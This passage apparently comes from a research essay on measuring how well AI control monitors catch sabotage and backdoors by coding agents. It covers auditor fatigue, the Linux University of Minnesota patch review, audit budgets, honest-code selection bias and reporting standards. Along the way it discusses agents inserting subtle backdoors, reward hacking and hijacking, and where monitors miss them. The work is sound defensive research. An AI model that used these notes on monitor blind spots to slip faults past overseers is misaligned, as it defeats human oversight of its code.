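The evidence from security work is thinner. Kaspersky, a security company, summarises an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 1%, 5% or 20% of participants' emails were attacks. The rarer the attacks were, the more often people missed them. The experiment had only 33 participants, all students. Each handled 300 emails, so those in the 1% group received only about three attacks each.

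Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on code review, and the effect may be smaller there. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, people looked for a letter T among twelve shapes and took about three seconds to decide that it was absent. Some misses in such tasks happen because people press the wrong key, and they correct these if they can take back their last response. An auditor who spends 45 minutes on a change is unlikely to miss a backdoor that way.

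Other causes could apply to slow work as well. One common explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and an auditor who has cleared 200 flags in a row has good reason to expect nothing from the next. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) gives another cause in its title, and an auditor's mind has plenty of time to wander during a long audit. The direction of the effect therefore probably carries over to code review, but the 27% and 92% figures should not be used in calculations.

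Many obvious remedies have failed in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues list forced delays before answering and live feedback showing people which parts of the display they have not yet looked at. Having two people search has produced mixed results.

Adding known targets worked better. Becker and colleagues showed 102 students 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a target. The students found more of these targets when the researchers added 50 displays, either all with known targets or a mix of known targets and blanks, and told them the right answer after each one. Airport security already does something similar by inserting fake weapons into images of real bags.

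A team could likewise mix changes with known backdoors into its auditors' queue, as long as it kept them out of the real project. This would also measure how many backdoors the auditors recognise. At the laboratory's ratio of one to five, about 167 of every 1,000 audits would go to planted changes. Choosing which backdoors to plant is the harder problem. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the added displays contained it. Planted backdoors might therefore train auditors to find similar ones but help little with kinds that nobody thought to plant.

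A team could instead ask auditors to look for any serious fault. If about 11% of repository changes are wrong, as in the SWE-bench estimate, auditors who recognised every fault would find one in roughly every nine flags and would have less reason to give up early. But the second experiment is a reason for caution here too, because frequent honest bugs will help auditors find a backdoor that looks like an honest bug but may not help them find one that doesn't.

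### The re-examination of Linux commits

A large audit of the Linux kernel in 2021 shows what people can settle when they have expert knowledge and a strong reason to look. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the kernel's maintainers several deliberately flawed patches under false names, as an experiment on the review process. The following April, another developer at the university sent poor patches under his own name. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, concluded that the experiment was still going on.

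Edge reported at the time that Kroah-Hartman had prepared to revert 190 earlier commits from the university and had set aside 68 more to examine more closely. Kroah-Hartman called the university's submissions "almost universally wrong". Another maintainer looked at four accepted patches from the developer and reported that three added security holes. The developer said his patches came from a new analysis tool that was not very accurate, but Kroah-Hartman did not believe him.

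The explanation was true. The Slashdot post *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, by destinyland, quotes a later account from the news site LWN. By 22 April, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of leading kernel developers, had stated that the recent patches appeared to be in good faith. Experienced maintainers had found real faults and inferred malice, largely because they knew of earlier malice.

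The board then organised a review of 435 commits connected with the university, and Mason, Rostedt and colleagues (2021) give the results in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*.

| Result | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 38 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed or reverted | 25 |
| Incorrect and removed at the author's request | 1 |
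| Submitted as a deliberate flaw, but valid | 1 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |

Mason and colleagues count 39 commits to revert and replace, one more than the 38 here, because they include the deliberate submission. Excluding the last three rows, 64 of 413 honest commits (15.5%) were faulty. Most of the commits came from research projects that used automated tools to look for obscure bugs, and the reviewers may have missed some faults, so this figure is not a base rate for kernel work.

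The odd case is the only commit in the table that was meant to be harmful. Its submitters misunderstood how the kernel handles a certain kind of driver, so their intended flaw was actually a valid change, and a maintainer accepted it. The board later removed it because it was submitted under a false name. An auditor would have been right to pass the code even though the intent behind it was malicious.

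Maintainers had rejected or ignored every patch that was meant to be flawed and actually was. Mason and colleagues conclude that the review process worked as intended, but LWN reports that the planted bugs were not always the reason for rejection. A reviewer who rejects a flawed patch for bad style has not recognised the sabotage, and might accept a tidier version.

The board settled questions of intent mostly with evidence from outside the code. The researchers published a list of the patches they had sent and explained each one. They said that one patch sent under a false name was an ordinary fix that they had sent from the wrong account by mistake. Mason and colleagues found that the researchers' other work supported this, because it listed the same function as a suspected bug. They also found an earlier attempt at the same fix under a real name. A team that audits a coding agent may have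 a full record of its session, which the board lacked, but can't count on a truthful confession from the agent.

The Linux Technical Advisory Board's list of commits to examine was incomplete. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) confirmed the board's results but added a visiting student's email address that the board had missed, with four more patches.

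The review took two weeks. According to a reader comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the board thanked 85 developers for their help, or about one for every five commits. Many of them maintained the code in question, so they already knew it better than an auditor new to the project would. At 45 minutes per commit, the review would have taken 326 hours, although many of the patches were small and may have needed less time.

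### When honest bugs pay for audits

A flag that leads to an honest bug is a false alarm for a sabotage monitor, but the audit is still useful. The Linux review found no working sabotage, though it did find 38 honest faults that had passed the original review and were still unfixed. At 45 minutes per commit, that is one fault for every 8.6 hours of work.

The board set out to remove flawed patches "regardless of intent", and kernel maintainers took the same view when they looked back on the episode later that year. Corbet reports that Kroah-Hartman called core developers "known good actors who are accidentally malicious", because they write most of the kernel's security bugs. Kroah-Hartman wanted the community to get better at catching all bugs, intentional or not.

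Whether this justifies a larger audit budget depends on what the bugs would have cost. Let *t* be the hours an audit takes, *q* the share of audits that find an honest bug which nobody would otherwise have caught in time, and *v* the hours that finding it saves. Let *m* be the share of audits that find sabotage and *V* the value of finding it, also in hours. An audit is worth doing if

*qv* + *mV* > *t*.

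With *t* at 0.75 hours and *q* at 11%, audits save more time than they take, even without catching any sabotage, if each honest bug found saves more than 6.8 hours. Finding a security hole in a widely used program could easily save that much, but finding a misaligned label would not.

In the invented example, keeping the old threshold of 2.33 on repository tasks instead of raising it to 4.49 means auditing 17,800 more honest changes, which takes 13,350 hours. If 11% of these audits find an honest bug, they turn up about 1,960 bugs. If malicious scores have not shifted, the lower threshold also lets auditors catch about 6.8 more malicious changes.

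| Hours saved per honest bug | Net cost of the extra audits | Net hours per extra malicious change caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,350 hours | 1,960 |
| 2 | 9,430 hours | 1,390 |
| 5 | 3,560 hours | 520 |
| 7 | None, with about 360 hours saved | None |

The table favours the audits by assuming that auditors recognise every fault and that ordinary review and testing would have caught none of them. If auditors found only half the bugs, each bug they found would have to save 13.6 hours for the audits to save as much time as they take. Lowering the threshold also adds less suspicious flags, which may contain fewer bugs than the more suspicious ones.

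Honest bugs also take up time that auditors could spend looking for sabotage. If auditors find one in 11% of audits, and confirming and reporting it takes another two hours, the average audit time rises from 0.75 to 0.97 hours. Auditors can then complete only 773 audits in the 750 hours that would have been enough for 1,000.

A team can check whether the monitor helps to find honest bugs by having auditors also read a small random sample of unflagged changes. If they find bugs in these just as often as in flagged changes, the bugs are a reason to review more code, but not to lower the monitor's threshold. If flagged changes contain more bugs, the monitor is helping to find them, and part of the ordinary quality-control budget could reasonably go towards the audits. Reading the sample also gives the team a chance of finding sabotage that the monitor missed.

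None of this applies to puzzles. A bug in a puzzle solution that nobody will use does no harm, so in a test built on puzzles, every flag on honest code takes up the auditor's time without any benefit.

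## How the choice of honest code changes a safety measurement

If honest repository work looks more suspicious than honest puzzle code, a monitor test built on puzzles may overstate safety. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Honest repository work gets more high scores than honest puzzle code, so the threshold that flags 1% of it is higher.
2. The scores of malicious work rise by less than the threshold does.
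3. The audit budget still covers only 1% of honest work.
4. The monitor therefore catches a smaller share of malicious work.

Let *s* be the score of a malicious puzzle solution and *θ* the puzzle threshold. Suppose that on repository tasks the threshold rises by Δ<sub>h</sub> and every malicious score by Δ<sub>m</sub>. The catch rate is then

P(*s* + Δ<sub>m</sub> > *θ* + Δ<sub>h</sub>) = P(*s* > *θ* + Δ<sub>h</sub> − Δ<sub>m</sub>).

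This is the catch rate on puzzles with the threshold raised by Δ<sub>h</sub> − Δ<sub>m</sub>, so the conclusion follows if the premises are true. The conclusion could also be true if malicious scores fell and honest scores did not rise.

### Scores of honest repository work

The case that honest repository work scores higher is mostly indirect, based on the bugs, guesses and old workarounds that such work contains. There is better evidence that a monitor's scores can vary greatly with the kind of honest work. Zhou and Sehwag (2026), in *RSI Control*, collected 395 honest runs in which agents did jobs from the training of a smaller AI model. One monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave an average score of 45 out of 100 to runs that trained a reward model, which grades another model's answers. Its average for each other stage of training was between 7 and 18.

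The agents were allowed to check their progress on the public benchmark that graded them, as long as they did not train on it. Many studied the items they had failed and wrote new training data of the same type. This permitted practice caused most of the difference, because Sol flagged it as a sign of pursuing something other than the task. It accounted for 62 of the 71 honest runs that Sol scored above 50. None of these jobs was a puzzle, so the result does not measure the effect of moving from puzzles to repositories. The result also depends on the monitor, since Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 99% of the same runs a score of 5 or less.

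The best objection is that a repository gives the monitor context. In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a function that requests memory through `erealloc` and then copies text into that memory. Standard functions of this type return a null pointer when memory runs out, so a model that sees only this code can reasonably report a fault. But the project's own `erealloc` stops the program instead, so the code is safe. *VULPO* (2025) also attributes false alarms to safety checks outside the code the model sees.

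When given the surrounding code, the best model that Li, Xu and colleagues tested correctly judged whether a program was vulnerable 67% of the time, with a precision close to 80%. In earlier tests without that context, models had performed close to chance. But the precision figure depends on the share of vulnerable programs, which was half in this test. If only one in 100 were vulnerable, the same error rates would give a precision of about 4%.

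More material can also make detection harder. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) found that AI reviewers caught 50% to 60% of attacks on real projects when they read one pull request at a time, but only 16% to 22% when they read a long series together. A puzzle statement already contains everything a monitor needs to judge the solution, so context mostly removes a disadvantage that monitors have only on repository tasks. It is therefore a weak reason to expect honest repository code to score lower than honest puzzle code.

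### Scores of malicious repository work

The evidence that malicious work does not gain as much comes mainly from agents that cheat. In both *ImpossibleBench* and the comparison by Quan and colleagues, monitors caught less of the cheating on longer tasks. Three monitors in Quan and colleagues' comparison also raised slightly fewer false alarms on long runs, but lowering their thresholds until false alarms were as frequent as on shorter runs would probably not have recovered all of the lost detection.

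However, harm in a working system may be easier to see than a wrong answer to a puzzle. A puzzle backdoor only has to print the wrong number for a rare input. Someone who attacks a working system usually wants access, data or money, and the agent has to take some action to get them.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) offers some support for this objection. The paper tests AlignmentCheck, a monitor prompt released by Meta for checking whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck caught 88% of the hijacked runs from AgentDojo and flagged 3.8% of the honest ones. Its input included only the user's request and the agent's actions, not the material in which the attackers had hidden their instructions.

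But an agent can insert a subtle fault in code without doing anything unusual. If it writes `= 0` instead of `== 0`, as in the Linux backdoor attempt, it may well have been asked to edit that file. The objection is therefore strong for theft and unauthorised access during a session, but weak for faults that cause damage once the code is in use.

Puzzle tests can also make monitors look slightly worse than they are. In *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, Debsarkar and Nahata (2026) checked the 172 programs labeled as backdoors in a standard test set built on APPS. Seventeen had backdoors that triggered only on inputs the puzzle rules out, and seven gave a wrong answer on a public test. Good monitors tended to give these 24 programs lower suspicion scores than real backdoors, which reduced the monitors' measured performance. Removing the 24 programs raised the AUROC of published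 monitors by a median of 0.01.

### A fixed audit budget

A project also has tests and reviewers, which may stop sabotage that the monitor misses. If the monitor catches a share *c* and the other checks stop a share *r* of the rest, the share stopped overall is

1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*).

In the invented example with bell curves, the catch rate fell from 75% on puzzles to 37% or 7% on repository tasks. To bring the total share of sabotage stopped back to 75%, the other checks would have to stop 60% of what the monitor missed in the first case, or 73% in the second.

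Ordinary tests are unlikely to do that, because a competent saboteur makes sure the code passes every test it can see. Checks the agent has not seen are more promising. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) studies a review process that runs its own checks and lets the reviewer abstain when none is available. Nobody has measured *r* for sabotage by coding agents. A whole project can therefore be safer than a monitor's catch rate suggests, even if the puzzle test overstated the monitor's contribution.

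The budget itself may also change: honest bugs can justify more audits, but longer audits leave time for fewer.

### Who wrote the honest code

Even within puzzles, the choice of honest code affects the result. In the APPS test set, people wrote the honest solutions and language models wrote the backdoors. Debsarkar and Nahata removed all comments and trained a simple classifier on counts of words and word pairs. Its AUROC was 0.806, higher than that of 20 of 24 language models that had served as monitors on the same set. The median for those models was 0.610.

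To find out how much of this was due to who wrote the code, they had Claude Sonnet 5 write its own honest and backdoored solutions, then retrained the classifier on each combination of authors for 99 puzzles.

| Honest solutions by | Backdoors by | AUROC of the word counts |
|---|---|---|
| People | Older models | 0.789 |
| People | Sonnet 5 | 0.953 |
| Sonnet 5 | Older models | 0.905 |
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 | 0.749 |

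Honest and backdoored programs were easiest to tell apart in the two combinations where Sonnet 5 wrote only one of the two classes, although a change of author does not in itself make a backdoor more obvious. Some clues remained when Sonnet 5 wrote both classes, partly because the two prompts led it to lay out its programs differently. When Debsarkar and Nahata asked for honest solutions in nearly the same words as backdoored ones, the last figure fell to 0.693.

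They do not claim that published monitors use these clues. Their own monitor, Sonnet 5 with written instructions and no special training, seemed to rely little on authorship. But a monitor trained on such pairs could learn to recognise the author, and would then be of little use on an agent that writes both the honest and the malicious code.

The monitor's threshold also depends on the honest code. On the 54 puzzles where both backdoors were valid, Debsarkar and Nahata chose the threshold at which the Sonnet 5 monitor flagged 2% of honest solutions.

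| Honest solutions that set the threshold | Older models' backdoors caught | Sonnet 5's backdoors caught |
|---|---|---|
| People's | 78% | 61% |
| Sonnet 5's | 83% | 74% |

The monitor caught 74% of Sonnet 5's backdoors when the honest solutions came from Sonnet 5, 13 percentage points more than when they came from humans. Only the honest code changed. The 74% is more relevant to a team that uses Sonnet 5 as its agent, so in this case the human solutions understated the monitor's performance. Neither figure is precise, because with 99 honest solutions, a threshold set for a 2% false alarm rate depends on the two that score highest. The monitor may also give lower suspicion scores to code from its own model.

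### Which honest runs to leave out

Many researchers keep only honest solutions that pass the tests. Debsarkar and Nahata did this, and Sonnet 5's honest solutions passed on only 77% of 1,444 puzzles. The failed solutions that this rule removes can be the honest ones a monitor is most likely to flag by mistake. In Kezendirane's larger study, the 8B monitor with the checklist prompt flagged 77 of the 162 honest runs that failed and 39 of the 113 that succeeded. Keeping only the successes would have lowered its false alarm rate from 42% to 35%.

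Whether the test set should include failing changes depends on what the monitor will read in use. The set should leave them out if the project's automatic tests reject them before they reach the monitor, and include them if the monitor reads each edit as the agent makes it.

Another common rule is to drop honest runs that look too suspicious to a strong model. Twelve of the 550 honest system administration runs were replaced for this reason. Kimi K3 flagged 2.4% of the final set. If it had also flagged all 12 replaced runs, its rate on the original set would have been up to about 4.6%. Under the same assumption, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate would have risen from 31.5% to at most about 34%. The rule can therefore distort results proportionally more for monitors with few false alarms, which teams are most likely to want.

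The size of this bias depends on how often monitors agree. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a collection of 517 coding sessions, 249 of them honest. The three best models gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time, though this figure includes sessions with cheating as well as honest ones. Zhou and Sehwag's three monitors rarely flagged the same honest runs. With each threshold set to flag 2% of honest runs, no honest run triggered all three monitors and only three triggered two.

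*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) warns of a similar bias. Safe runs that raised no alarm are easy to collect from routine work, but they may not resemble the safe runs that do raise one.

Keeping every run has its own cost, because some supposedly honest runs contain misconduct. In the public sessions that Zhang studied, each of two kinds of severe misconduct appeared in about 2%. Suppose 2% of a test set is mislabelled in this way, and a monitor flags 80% of the misconduct and 1% of the work that is truly honest. Its measured false alarm rate would be

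0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 80% = 2.6%.

Mislabelled runs could also make the threshold too high. If they had the highest scores and the researchers allowed only 1% of the set to exceed the threshold, half of the misconduct would fall below it. But if a monitor is meant to detect only sabotage, it may be correct to label an agent's careless shortcuts as honest.

A narrow screening rule avoids some of these problems. Zhou and Sehwag had a model that was not one of their monitors check only whether a run had used the grading benchmark as training data. This removed 4 of the 395 honest runs and changed none of the thresholds. Where no clear rule exists, researchers can report results with and without the doubtful runs.

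### Clues that have nothing to do with sabotage

The way researchers choose honest items sometimes reveals which ones are honest. Debsarkar and Nahata built a second classifier that used only a puzzle's difficulty, number of tests and statement length, without any code, and it still had an AUROC of 0.766.

Failed attacks made the number of tests a clue to whether a puzzle was backdoored. Of the 892 test puzzles that had a backdoor, 720 had one that did not work, so the test set used the human solutions to those puzzles as honest items instead. Backdoors are easier to hide in puzzles with fewer tests, so the puzzles with working backdoors had 21 tests on average, while the honest ones had 39. Researchers can avoid this difference by choosing honest items without regard to whether an attack succeeded.

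Agents' runs contain other clues to whether they are honest or attacking. In five collections where the same three models produced both kinds of run, Debsarkar and Nahata tried to tell them apart by the number of characters alone. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.80. In the system administration runs, the input to every shell call was originally labelled `command` in honest runs and `cmd` in attacking ones. A monitor could have scored perfectly by checking that label, so the makers changed the honest runs to use `cmd` too.

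Even a sensible clean-up rule can affect honest and hijacked runs differently. Abbasi and colleagues removed AgentDojo runs with fewer than two tool calls, which took out 38% of the honest runs and 3% of the hijacked ones. They also trained a word-count classifier on AgentDrift, a collection of artificial agent runs. Its AUROC was 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.520 on AgentDojo. One of its clues was the year "2026", which appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's ordinary honest runs and under 5% of its attacked ones.

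### The mix of runs in a test

Abbasi and colleagues also measured how a detector's precision depends on the share of hard negatives, which are honest runs that resemble attacks. They used a simple detector that caught 77% of the attacked runs in AgentDrift, and calculated its precision assuming that 2% of runs are attacked.

| Honest runs in the test | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
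| Ordinary runs only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

The detector, the attacks and the base rate were the same in each row, but precision varied threefold. A precision figure therefore means little unless the researchers describe their honest runs as well as their base rate.

In TRACE, the mix of honest and cheating sessions also affects how the monitor judges each one. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, writing the honest ones to resemble particular kinds of cheating, and three software engineers checked them. Deshpande and colleagues then gave monitors either one session at a time or a group of five or ten. GPT-5.2's detection score was 45% on single sessions and 63% on groups. This score combines performance on cheating and honest sessions, so it is not the percentage of cheating sessions caught.

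Deshpande and colleagues also varied the honest share of each group of sessions from 25% to 90%. As that share rose, every model became better at naming the kind of cheating in the sessions it had correctly flagged. They suggest that more honest examples help a model to tell normal behaviour from cheating. A test in which half the sessions contain cheating might therefore understate how well a monitor that reads sessions in groups would do on real work, nearly all of which is honest. The finding does not apply to a monitor that reads each session separately, because its scores cannot depend on the other sessions.

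### How many honest runs a claim needs

Gao's formula for setting a threshold also limits what a test with no false alarms can establish. At 95% confidence, *n* independent honest runs without an alarm still allow a false alarm rate as high as

*f* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

| Honest runs, none flagged | False alarm rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 99 | 3.0% |
| 550 | 0.55% |
| 825 | 0.36% |
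| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A monitor that flagged none of 550 honest runs could still raise about 550 false alarms in 100,000 honest changes. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 runs if none triggers an alarm, and about 4,700 if one does.

Repeated runs of the same task give less information than runs of different tasks. The 550 system administration runs cover only 116 tasks. If every run of a task got the same verdict, the set would give only as much information as 116 independent runs, and a result with no alarms would be consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 2.6%. Adding new tasks and projects is therefore usually more useful than repeating old ones.

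### What to report

A report of a safety measurement should let readers judge whether its honest runs resemble the work the monitor will check. It should state who or what wrote the honest work, what instructions the agent had, and which projects the tasks came from. It should also give the screening rules, the number of runs each rule removed from each class, and how missing answers were handled. For example, the AlignmentCheck monitor refused to answer 174 times on AgentDojo, and Abbasi and colleagues followed its standard rule of counting a refusal as a flag. Its false alarm rate on honest runs was 3.8% with those refusals included and 2.8% without them.

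Researchers should give the catch rate at several low false alarm rates, because a comparison can change with the threshold. In Debsarkar and Nahata's test with human honest solutions, the monitor's catch rate was higher for the older models' backdoors than for Sonnet 5's, by 19 percentage points at a false alarm rate of 1%, 17 at 2% and 8 at 5%.

Results should also be reported separately for each kind of task. Otherwise, a monitor could get a good AUROC by giving high scores to tasks where misconduct is common. *hacktrace* (2026), which detects cheating on programming problems, avoids this by comparing runs of the same problem and averaging over problems. It reports the pooled result separately. Under one of its labels, three problems supplied 80% of the 333 positive runs, so a pooled catch rate would mostly reflect those three.

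Precision can't be interpreted without a base rate. Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven evaluations of detectors for agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share. At a base rate of 2%, AlignmentCheck with Sonnet 5.5 would have a precision of 32% on AgentDojo but 5% on AgentDrift. Its catch rate was almost the same on both, but it flagged 31% of the honest runs on AgentDrift.

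Finally, Debsarkar and Nahata recommend publishing the scores of simple baselines, such as word counts and length, next to those of the monitor. An invented example of a complete entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Honest work | 3,200 changes to 400 projects by the agent under test, half bug fixes and half new features |
| Malicious work | 400 changes by the same agent to the same projects, also half and half, each with a backdoor that a person confirmed |
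| Screening | Removed 40 honest and 5 malicious changes that did not compile; no screening by suspicion score |
| Missing answers | 12, all counted as flags |
| Catch rate | 70% at a false alarm rate of 2%, 58% at 1%, 31% at 0.1% |
| By kind of task, at the 1% threshold | Bug fixes: 67% caught, 0.4% false alarms; new features: 49% caught, 1.6% false alarms |
| Baselines | AUROC of 0.55 for word counts and 0.52 for length |
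| Assumed base rate | 1 in 10,000, for a precision of 0.6% at the 1% threshold |
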